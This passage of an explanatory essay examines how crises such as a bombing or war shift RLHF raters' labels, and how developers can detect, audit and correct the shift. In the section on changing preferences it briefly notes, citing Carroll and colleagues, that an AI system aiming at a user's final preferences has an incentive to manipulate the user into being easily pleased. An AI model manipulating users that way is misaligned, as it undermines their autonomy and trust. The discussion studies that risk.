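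Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a small set of repeated items can give useful information at an affordable price, which is true for finding careless raters or large changes of opinion. For a typical attack, a few hundred labels would probably miss the effect, and a result of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that there was none. Developers can gain some precision by pooling related anchor items, although several labels from one person are not independent. They also need to choose the main comparison in advance, because testing 100 items separately would be expected to produce about five significant shifts by chance.

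More labels cannot make up for having only one affected office. If that office's manager changed in the week of the bombing, even a thousand labels from each rater could not separate the effects of the two events. A developer would need raters at several affected sites, or evidence from several crises.

### Using the news to date the exposure

Unlike a bombing, a slow escalation between two countries has no obvious date, and raters in different places may become alarmed at different times. Researchers can use the news to estimate when raters in each place became alarmed.

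One tool is a list of 240 English threat words, such as "attack", "crisis", "toxic" and "unstable", that the psychologist Michele Gelfand built with colleagues. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Threatening Language Can Be Contagious* (2022), algorithms searched Twitter, Wikipedia and other websites for words that tend to appear alongside talk of threats, and the researchers kept those that did so most often across all three sources. Over a century, Americans approved more of the president and were more ethnocentric in periods when their newspapers used more of these words. Gelfand and Choi (2023) note that anyone can apply the list to English text. A developer could count the words in the news that raters probably saw each day, then check whether labels on the anchor items rise and fall with the count.

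The words on the list fit almost any danger, so a war, a hurricane or an epidemic would all raise the count. This makes the list useful for studying fear in general but less useful for isolating a geopolitical crisis. The list is also available only in English, and many raters read the news in other languages.

Economists have built narrower measures. The *AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) uses a language model to score individual articles from three American newspapers for geopolitical risk. The overall index is daily, with monthly series for individual countries and for types of event such as terrorism. But American newspapers are a poor guide to what people elsewhere fear. Caldara and Iacoviello's older country indices explicitly capture the American view of risks involving each country.

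For raters abroad, Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* are a better match. They measure the share of articles in each country's own press that discuss geopolitical risk, using search terms in 15 languages. They cover India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, but not Kenya, Israel or Ukraine. The general indices are monthly, so they would blur a reaction that lasted three weeks.

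These indices all measure what newspapers print. A rater may ignore the news, or may hear sirens that no foreign newspaper reports. The indices are therefore best for setting the dates of a crisis before anyone looks at the labels, which stops an analyst from choosing the dates that produce the largest shift. To find out how raters feel, a developer has to ask them. The questions should cover both fear and anger, because the two can push judgments in different directions. They should come at the end of a session, because asking about terrorism before raters label could influence the labels.

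### Separating changed raters from changed work

A crisis can change more than raters' attitudes, and anchor items help to tell these changes apart. The table shows how each kind of change would affect the labels that continuing raters give to anchor items.

| What changed | Anchor labels from continuing raters | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' attitudes | Shift | Compare with raters elsewhere |
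| The questions users ask | Stay the same | Compare the subjects of old and new prompts |
| The people doing the rating | Stay the same | Compare newcomers with continuing raters |
| The guidelines | Shift when the new version arrives | Keep some raters on the old version |
| The models writing the answers | Stay the same | Have raters compare old answers with new ones |

Two of these changes shift the anchor labels, and they can easily coincide. If a company tightens its guidelines the morning after a bombing, dates alone won't separate the effect of the new guidelines from the effect of the raters' anger. The cleanest solution is to keep a random half of the raters on the old guidelines for two weeks. Both halves will have seen the same news, so any difference between them comes from the guidelines. Any shift that remains among raters on the old guidelines must have another cause.

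A developer should be careful about which factors to adjust for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it against their hypothesis about raters' state of mind if drift in the labels disappeared after adjusting for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes. That is a sensible test of whether raters changed. But if a company wrote a guideline out of fear because of the attack, that guideline is also part of the crisis effect, and adjusting for it would remove that part from the results.

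Companies can give the same anchor items to a model that judges answers in place of people. If its labels change in the week of an attack, the likely cause is an update to the model or an edit to its instructions, both of which are easy to check.

### Auditing the trained model

Outsiders rarely see a company's labels, but they can test its models. The most direct test for parochial values uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for a person's nationality or name. In the earlier example of a landlord deciding whether to give a tenant another month, an auditor would collect many answers about a tenant named Mohammed and many about one named Peter, then compare how often the model recommends eviction. Using several names from each group reduces the effect of any single name. Adding a foreign group that nobody blames for the attack would show whether any hostility extends to foreigners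 in general or is directed at the group blamed in the news, as it usually was in the courts.

The company can also run this test on its reward model, where it is more sensitive because scores can change before the model's advice does. Suppose the reward model scores the patient answer 0.5 higher than the eviction answer when the tenant is Peter, but only 0.3 higher when he is Mohammed. This difference of 0.2 may come from prejudice absorbed in pretraining rather than from a crisis. If the difference was only 0.1 in a reward model trained the same way without the crisis labels, the other 0.1 probably came from those labels. Training each version several times would show how much the difference varies by chance.

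A war also produces competing accounts of the same events, and a model can favor one without stating anything false. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, tested several models on the war between Russia and Ukraine. They paired neutral English statements about events with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and Telegram channels, and measured which side's text each model's output was closer to in meaning. They also examined the outputs for signs of leaning, such as emotional language or the choice of place names. Each model had its own leaning, which persisted across prompts and which standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect.

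Such a test is therefore a useful addition to fact-checking, but it doesn't show where a leaning came from. The training text is at least as plausible a source as the raters. Shabat and colleagues compared finished models, but tracing a leaning to preference data would require comparing one model before and after preference training.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that compares models' answers to 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral requests for information, and 50 borderline safety questions. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model and measures features such as how soon an answer offers comfort and how much practical advice follows. If distressed raters had taught a model to be comforting, the change should be concentrated in its answers to distressing prompts, whereas a generally warmer model would also be warmer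 on neutral ones. Their planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model, taken after successive stages of training.

To look for a crisis effect, an auditor could replace the prompts about trauma and loneliness with prompts about suspects, surveillance and refugees, and keep the neutral ones for comparison. The auditor would also have to measure different features, perhaps including how often an answer mentions a suspect's rights. A clear result would show only that one stage of training had made the model harsher on those subjects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that attributing such a pattern to raters' state of mind requires data on the raters or a controlled experiment.

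### Why an ordinary test set can miss the shift

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on labels set aside before training. This catches many mistakes, but not a shift that the training and test labels share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a blind spot in current evaluations.

The test can even rank the wrong model higher. Suppose 46 percent of raters prefer the stricter of two answers in calm times and 54 percent prefer it during a crisis. A reward model trained on the crisis labels learns to score the stricter answer higher, so it agrees with 54 percent of the test labels from the same weeks. An older reward model that scores the milder answer higher agrees with only 46 percent. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the newer model, but the older one would be more accurate on labels from a calm month.

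Testing a model on choices from a different time or place would help detect a crisis effect, but testing it on more choices from the same weeks wouldn't. Keswani and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on later sessions. For three of the four training sessions, the model's error rate on the people with the least stable choices rose as the gap between training and test sessions grew. A random split of all the choices would have hidden that trend by mixing early and late choices together.

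A developer could keep three sets of labels on the same anchor items: one from before the crisis, one from the affected raters during it, and one from raters elsewhere at the same time. If a new reward model agrees more than the old one with the affected raters' crisis labels and less with the other two sets, it has probably learned the crisis effect. Overall accuracy won't show this because most prompts have nothing to do with the crisis. The developer therefore has to report results separately for security, migration and similar subjects.

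## Which judgments to train on, and how to correct the data

Even if the checks convince a developer that the railway station bombing changed how raters judge answers about detention, the labels may not need correcting. The raters may have made a mistake out of fear or anger, or learned something about the danger. Before changing any labels, the developer has to decide whose judgment the model should follow, which no statistical method can determine.

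### Calm judgment and experience of the crisis

One good reason to train on calm judgments is that people in a crisis often break their own standards. Students who believed an attacker had escaped punishment seemed to pay less attention to whether other people had meant to cause harm. American judges became less lenient toward Hispanic defendants after attacks in which no Hispanic person took part. Americans surveyed after September 11 put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism within a year at 20 percent, which would have meant more than 50 million people, and few of them would defend that estimate today. Another reason is that a model stays in use long after its labels are collected, and most of its users will not be living through the crisis that the raters were in.

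But calm people can be wrong too, particularly about dangers they have never faced. A rater in a peaceful city might mark down an answer that tells a family to keep water and documents by the door, because it sounds alarmist. A rater under shelling knows how long it takes to reach a shelter and which rumors get people killed. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a philosophical argument that often only the people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. The argument also applies to people who come under suspicion because of a crisis, such as a Muslim passenger whom airport guards now stop on every trip.

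*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates the harm of holding on to old values. Each of 1,000 simulated people had an AI assistant. The people gradually adopted values that suited their environment, while the assistants pulled them back toward their earlier values. The stronger this pull, the longer people took to recover from a sudden change in the environment. If the environment changed steadily, the mathematics implies that a person's values would lag behind it by 20 steps without any pull, 40 at the default strength and 120 at five times that strength.

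The simulation assumes, however, that the change in the environment is permanent and that people are right to adapt to it. If a bombing causes three weeks of misdirected anger, a pull toward earlier values would help. The results therefore show the harm of ignoring a legitimate change, but a developer can't use them to determine which changes are legitimate.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight possible targets for an AI system when a person's preferences change, and found flaws in all of them. A system that follows the person's initial preferences can lock them in. If it follows their final preferences, it has an incentive to manipulate the person into being easily pleased. A developer can also treat one state of mind as the correct one, as anyone who chooses calm judgments does, but this requires a value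 judgment. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. They point out that exactly the same mathematics also fits a story in which the change in Bob looks desirable. Similarly, a fall in support from 73 to 60 raters in 100 could mean that some raters panicked or that they learned something.

They also propose a cautious target, under which the system acts only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. A developer could apply this idea by training only on comparisons where calm and crisis raters agree. Where the raters disagree, the policy would keep whatever tendency it had from earlier training, which may be no better than either group's judgment.

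### Testing whether a change is an error

A developer can still look for signs that a particular change was a mistake. The table lists four tests and how each can mislead.

| Does the change survive... | How to find out | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection? | Ask the same raters again after a few days' rest | They may repeat their old answer from memory |
| Better information? | Give raters checked facts about the danger, then ask again | Whoever picks the facts can steer the result |
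| A change of sides? | Swap the nationalities in the prompt | The two sides' situations may really differ |
| The end of the danger? | Repeat the comparison once the threat has passed | Prejudice can last too |

The change of sides is probably the most informative of these. If raters accept detention without trial for foreigners but not for citizens under the same suspicion, they need to name a relevant difference between the two, and nationality alone is a weak justification.

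Whether a change in judgment outlasts the danger is harder to interpret. While the bombers are at large, raters may rightly prefer an answer that tells travelers to avoid the station, and a month after the arrests they may rightly prefer the opposite. Neither label is an error, and the model needs to learn when each answer applies. Conversely, a change may last without being justified. Georgia's parole board treated Muslim prisoners more harshly for years after September 11, though their behavior in prison had not changed and nothing else about them seems to have justified it.

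### What the raters are there to do

How freely a developer may overrule raters also depends on why it asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

Some raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. If raters in this role change their standards after a bombing, the designers are free to overrule them. But the designers have seen the same news, and their own standards may have shifted too, so they should check the labels against examples they wrote before the attack.

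Raters can also provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. If the developer wants evidence about facts, it should ask whether the crisis made the raters better or worse informed. A nurse in a besieged city may know more than before about treating wounds without clean water, but less about how common attacks are across the country. If the developer wants to measure a community's opinion, a shift in opinion is part of the result, and removing it would make the measurement inaccurate. The developer then has to decide whether the model should represent opinion during the crisis or over a longer period.

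Raters with authority have a right to settle a question because they represent the public, much as a legislature does, even if the designers think their decision is mistaken. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, which would presumably include detention without trial. The role requires a random or representative group and a developer that has agreed to follow its decisions. Freelancers recruited by a vendor rarely meet either condition. Legislatures can vote in a panic, and some constitutions require a second vote after a delay for the most serious changes. A representative panel could likewise confirm its crisis decisions some months later without giving up its authority.

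One answer can involve all three roles. Whether its curfew hours are right is a matter of evidence, its tone is for the company to decide, and whether it should endorse detention is a political question. Coyne advises developers to collect these judgments separately and treat each kind differently. That is impossible with a single label for "the better answer", because correcting the label for politics also changes what the model learns about the curfew.

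### Waiting and asking again

The simplest correction is to stop collecting labels on the affected subjects until the reaction has passed. Raters can go on judging unaffected subjects, such as recipes and computer programs, in the meantime. The developer needs a rule for when to resume, such as waiting until ratings of the anchor items have been back at their earlier levels for two weeks.

Postponement does little harm if the reaction lasts three weeks, but in a war that lasts for years, it would leave the model without guidance on the subjects people most need to ask about. If only raters near the war stop work, they lose their income and the dataset lacks their knowledge. Paid leave or work on other subjects would be fairer and might produce better data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing material may make labels more reliable,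 though nobody has tested this in a crisis.

Alternatively, the developer can collect labels during the crisis and ask the same raters to judge the same answers again afterward. The closest evidence comes from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations immediately, and again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The researchers recorded 182 conversations and obtained second ratings for 71. Participants' trust in the answers changed, mostly downward. The participants attributed this to checking the answers against other sources and looking at their options again, not simply to the passage of time.

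Eight people rating advice on subjects such as shopping and travel can't tell us much about moral judgment in a war, but their explanation suggests that raters may need to wait and also find out how things turned out. However, once raters know that the three arrested men were innocent, hindsight may lead them to judge an answer by the outcome and not by what anyone could have known that night.

The developer should also avoid relabeling only the judgments that look wrong. Suppose 1,000 raters split evenly between a strict and a mild answer, and 20 percent of them would switch at random if asked again, about the highest rate Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney study. If the developer asks only the 500 who chose the strict answer, about 100 will switch to the mild one and nobody will switch the other way. Support for the strict answer falls from 50 to 40 percent although opinion has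 not changed. The developer can avoid this by choosing raters to ask again at random from both sides.

### Mixing periods and regions

A developer that can't wait can dilute the crisis labels with labels collected outside the crisis. In the railway station example, the survey-based estimate was that support for the answer defending trials would fall from 73 to 67 percent. If half of all labels on detention came from the crisis, average support would be 70 percent. If the developer limited crisis labels to a tenth, average support would be 72.4 percent. The limit has to apply to each subject separately, because crisis labels can be concentrated on a few subjects.

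Adding new raters dilutes the shift caused by a crisis but doesn't remove it, and the new raters bring their own values. The Israeli surveys suggest that differences between groups of raters can be larger than the effect of a crisis, so changing the mix of raters could shift the data more than the crisis did. Keeping each region's share the same before and after an attack reduces this risk.

Mixing can also teach the reward model to rely on irrelevant cues. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up cues such as the format of the text. Writing down in advance which standard applied to each pair helped the researchers avoid such conflicts. A typical attack would create far fewer contradictions than a dataset with two opposing standards, so the damage would probably be small. But the risk is a good reason to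 record the period and region of every label and give the reward model that information, so that it can account for the disagreement without relying on irrelevant cues.

### Reasons and discussion

If raters explain their choices, a developer can sometimes separate new knowledge from anger. Someone can check the claim that "the law already requires a judge to review each case weekly," whereas "these people only understand force" is not a fact about the three suspects. Keswani and colleagues call for such explanations because the right remedy depends on why people changed their judgments. Giving more weight to recent labels may suit a legitimate change, and training methods that tolerate noise suit random switching, but a temporary error that many raters share is neither legitimate nor random.

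Reasons can be unreliable, as Wu's swapped answers showed, and evidence that they improve training is mixed. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested reward models on records of an agent's behavior, a task that involved no moral judgment. Three people judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. Under one setting, adding reasons to a basic method raised its score from 33 to 65 percent. But a version with a regularization term, which restrains the reward model during training, scored 68 percent, about the same as the full method's 67 percent.

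It would be risky for a company to save time by having a model draft the reasons and asking raters to pick one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models sway people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. If the model has learned a distortion from an earlier crisis, its explanations could sway the raters who are supposed to correct that distortion.

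Raters who lived through the attack could also discuss a comparison with raters who did not, so that the judgment draws on both experience and distance. This requires a mixed group, a moderator with no stake in the result, and far more time than ordinary labeling. Colleagues in an office where everyone follows the same news may only reinforce each other's views.

The arguments that happen to come up will also affect judgments, as they did when interviewers challenged Americans' views on indefinite detention after September 11. Extra thinking time doesn't guarantee more consistent judgments either. In the kidney study, people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, even after Keswani and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each choice. A developer who tries discussion should collect private labels before and after it. Without both sets, the developer can't tell whether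 the group learned something or gave in to its loudest member. Ten raters who agree after discussion also no longer count as ten independent opinions.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer can keep all the labels in the dataset but give some of them less weight in training. For example, if half of the labels on detention come from the crisis, halving their weight reduces their share of the total weight from 50 to 33 percent. This also reduces precision somewhat, since 1,000 labels weighted this way are about as informative as 900 with equal weights.

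Deciding which labels to suspect is harder. Selecting them by date or region is easy, but it also penalizes raters who stayed calm. Several newer methods try to learn each label's reliability during training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes earlier methods that use signs such as how consistent a preference is, how hard it is to learn and how the model's scores for it change. The paper's own method relies on whether preferences stay consistent when the prompt varies, so it doesn't need a set of clean labels for comparison.

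Such methods target noisy labels, and labels from a crisis may not look noisy. If most raters have become harsher toward suspects, their labels will agree and stay the same when someone rewords the question. A method that rewards consistency could leave these labels uncorrected. In a long crisis, it might even give less weight to the calm minority, because their labels would now differ from the majority's.

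### Why favoring recent labels can backfire

Preferences also change for ordinary reasons, and developers have methods to keep a model up to date. Non-stationary direct preference optimization, or NS-DPO, is a good example. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from direct preference optimization and multiply each label's contribution to training by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}.$$

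Here $t$ is the period in which a rater gave the label, $T$ is the present period, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from period $T-1$, have a weight of 1. With a monthly discount of 0.9, labels one month older have a weight of 0.9, and those two months older have a weight of 0.81. If $\gamma$ were 1, all labels would count equally.

To test the method, Son and colleagues built datasets in which preferences changed over 100 time steps. In one, answers to questions about global issues gradually changed from typical American opinion to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60 percent of the time, compared with around 55 percent for methods that ignored dates. In other datasets with a sudden late change, its advantage reached 20 percentage points. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference.

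In all these tests, success meant matching the most recent preferences. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important. That is sensible when a change in preferences is legitimate and lasting, but in a crisis it magnifies the shift.

Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels every month for 24 months, and the last three months fall in a crisis. With equal weights, crisis labels are 3/24 of the data, or 12.5 percent. At a monthly discount of 0.9, their share of the total weight is

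$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2}{1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{23}} = \frac{2.71}{9.20} \approx 29\%.$$

If the developer goes on collecting labels after the crisis has ended, the crisis share falls, but slowly.

| Calm months after the crisis | Crisis share with equal weights | Crisis share with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 29% |
| 6 | 10% | 15% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 7.8% |

Favoring recent labels therefore makes the crisis effect worse for about a year and then begins to reduce it. Suppose calm raters split evenly on a question, the crisis shifts judgments by the average amount found in surveys, and training follows the idealized formula with $\lambda = 0.1$. The policy would then give the stricter answer about 58 percent of the time with equal weights and about 68 percent with the discount.

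A more recent method has a similar gap in its testing. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), the preferences of 75 percent of simulated users change over three rounds of training and then stay at their new values for the remaining seven. The paper argues that real preferences settle after a transition, which seems reasonable. But they may settle back at their original values, and this experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if they did.

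Favoring old labels instead would protect the model against a brief panic but leave it out of date after a lasting change in opinion. Nobody can tell during the first weeks which of the two is happening, so a developer that uses a discount could switch it off for the affected subjects until anchor items show whether opinion is returning to its earlier level.

### Predicting what calm raters would have said

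A more ambitious correction is to model threat as one cause of a label, estimate its effect, and subtract it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) applied this idea to simulated agents that moved around a simple grid and had false beliefs or gave in to short-term temptation. A standard method might infer that an agent who keeps missing the best option doesn't want it. By including the bias in the model, the researchers could estimate beliefs, biases and preferences together.

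For a pair of answers, the simplest version would be

$$r_A - r_B = d + \beta s,$$

where $s$ is the level of threat, from 0 in calm times to 1 just after the bombing, $d$ is the gap in score that calm raters would produce, and $\beta$ is the change that the threat causes. In the railway station example, the gap falls from about 1 to 0.7, so $d = 1$ and $\beta = -0.3$. The developer fits the reward model to all the labels, then sets $s$ to 0 when training the policy.

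This correction needs labels on the same kind of question at different levels of threat, and a good measure of threat. Raters' reports of fear are a poor measure, because people who worry more about terrorism may have held different views all along. If anger pushes some raters one way and fear pushes others the opposite way, a single $\beta$ can't describe both effects.

A deeper difficulty is that raters on the night of the bombing become frightened and also learn that a group can bomb stations. Setting $s$ to 0 removes the effects of both. To separate them, a developer could give a random half of the raters a factual briefing and see how much of the shift remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing labels given under neutral conditions with labels given under induced stress, but warn that such experiments need ethical review because they could retraumatize people.

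Even with plenty of labels, developers have to make assumptions to infer what raters value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether someone who acts oddly has odd values or makes mistakes. A rater who now prefers detention might support trials but be frightened, or might oppose trials even when calm, and the label would be the same. The developer has to assume that calm conditions reveal the rater's real values, which is again a choice of target.

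### Questions that nobody asked in calm times

Every correction described so far works best on questions that raters also judged before the crisis. Labels on questions about the crisis itself are the hardest to correct. After the bombing, for example, thousands of users ask whether "the three men arrested last night" should get bail. There are no labels for that question from before the crisis, because the men had not yet been arrested.

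Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why the usual statistical adjustment fails in this case. Adjusting for a rater's circumstances requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of reaching raters in each set of circumstances. If only raters in a crisis judge the bail question, there are no other raters' judgments to compare with theirs. Giving crisis labels less weight doesn't help either, because when every label on a question comes from the crisis, halving all the weights leaves the split unchanged.

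Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a partial solution. A reward model can generalize to new text if the features that matter to people, such as topic and tone, also occur in text that raters have already judged. The bail question resembles older questions about detention, so the developer could use the estimated effect of threat on those. Suppose 60 percent of crisis raters prefer an answer that defends bail. Adding back the 0.3 from the detention question predicts that 67 percent would prefer it in calm conditions. But the threat may not affect the two questions equally. If it had no effect on the bail question, the right figure would be 60 percent, and if it had twice the effect, 73 percent. The developer can't tell from the crisis labels which of these is closest.

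Other sources of calm judgment have their own faults. Raters in distant countries may be calm but know little about the local courts. Before any attack, a developer can ask raters to imagine one, though people may not foresee how they would feel or what they would learn. Labels from an earlier bombing may reflect the fear of that time, and labels collected a year later are biased by hindsight. If several sources agree, the developer can have some confidence in the result. If they disagree, it may be wiser to reward answers that state the known facts, the law and the main arguments on each side than to train on a preferred verdict.

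### When correction removes unwelcome opinions

Any method that can remove distortion can also remove views that a company dislikes. For example, raters whose country has been invaded might come to favor answers that support sending it weapons. A company that wants to keep selling to the invader could call this preference a crisis effect and filter it out. The raters would have no way of knowing, and the published description of the method would look like ordinary data cleaning.

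One warning sign is that a developer corrects shifts in only one direction. Israel's two crises of 2023 moved support for liberal democratic values in opposite directions. A developer who removed the fall and kept the rise would be enforcing liberal values. That may be defensible, but it would be the developer's own choice. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its model as the product of expert or public judgment while keeping much of the control itself. If the model then causes harm, the company appears less responsible than it is.

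Fixing the rules before a crisis makes this harder. For example, a company could commit to halving the weight of labels on a subject whenever ratings of its anchor items shift by more than 5 points in either direction relative to distant raters' ratings, and to restoring the weight once the difference falls below 2 points. The company would need enough anchor labels to measure shifts of that size. The rule should exempt matters of local fact, such as which roads are safe, and have an expiry date. Otherwise, it would discount the labels of people in a long war for as long as the war lasts. Raters from the affected region should have a say in the rule, since they may recognize local knowledge that distant observers would mistake for distortion.

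The company should also keep the original labels and train one reward model on them and another on the corrected ones. It can publish the subjects on which the two differ, with examples and the size of each difference, but without details that could identify raters in a war zone. Readers could see, for instance, that the correction changed which answer the model scored highest on detention and arms deliveries but not on evacuation advice. Independent auditors with access to the original labels could try a different correction rule and see how much the result depends on the company's choice. Where the two reward models produce practically the same behavior, the company can use the original labels.
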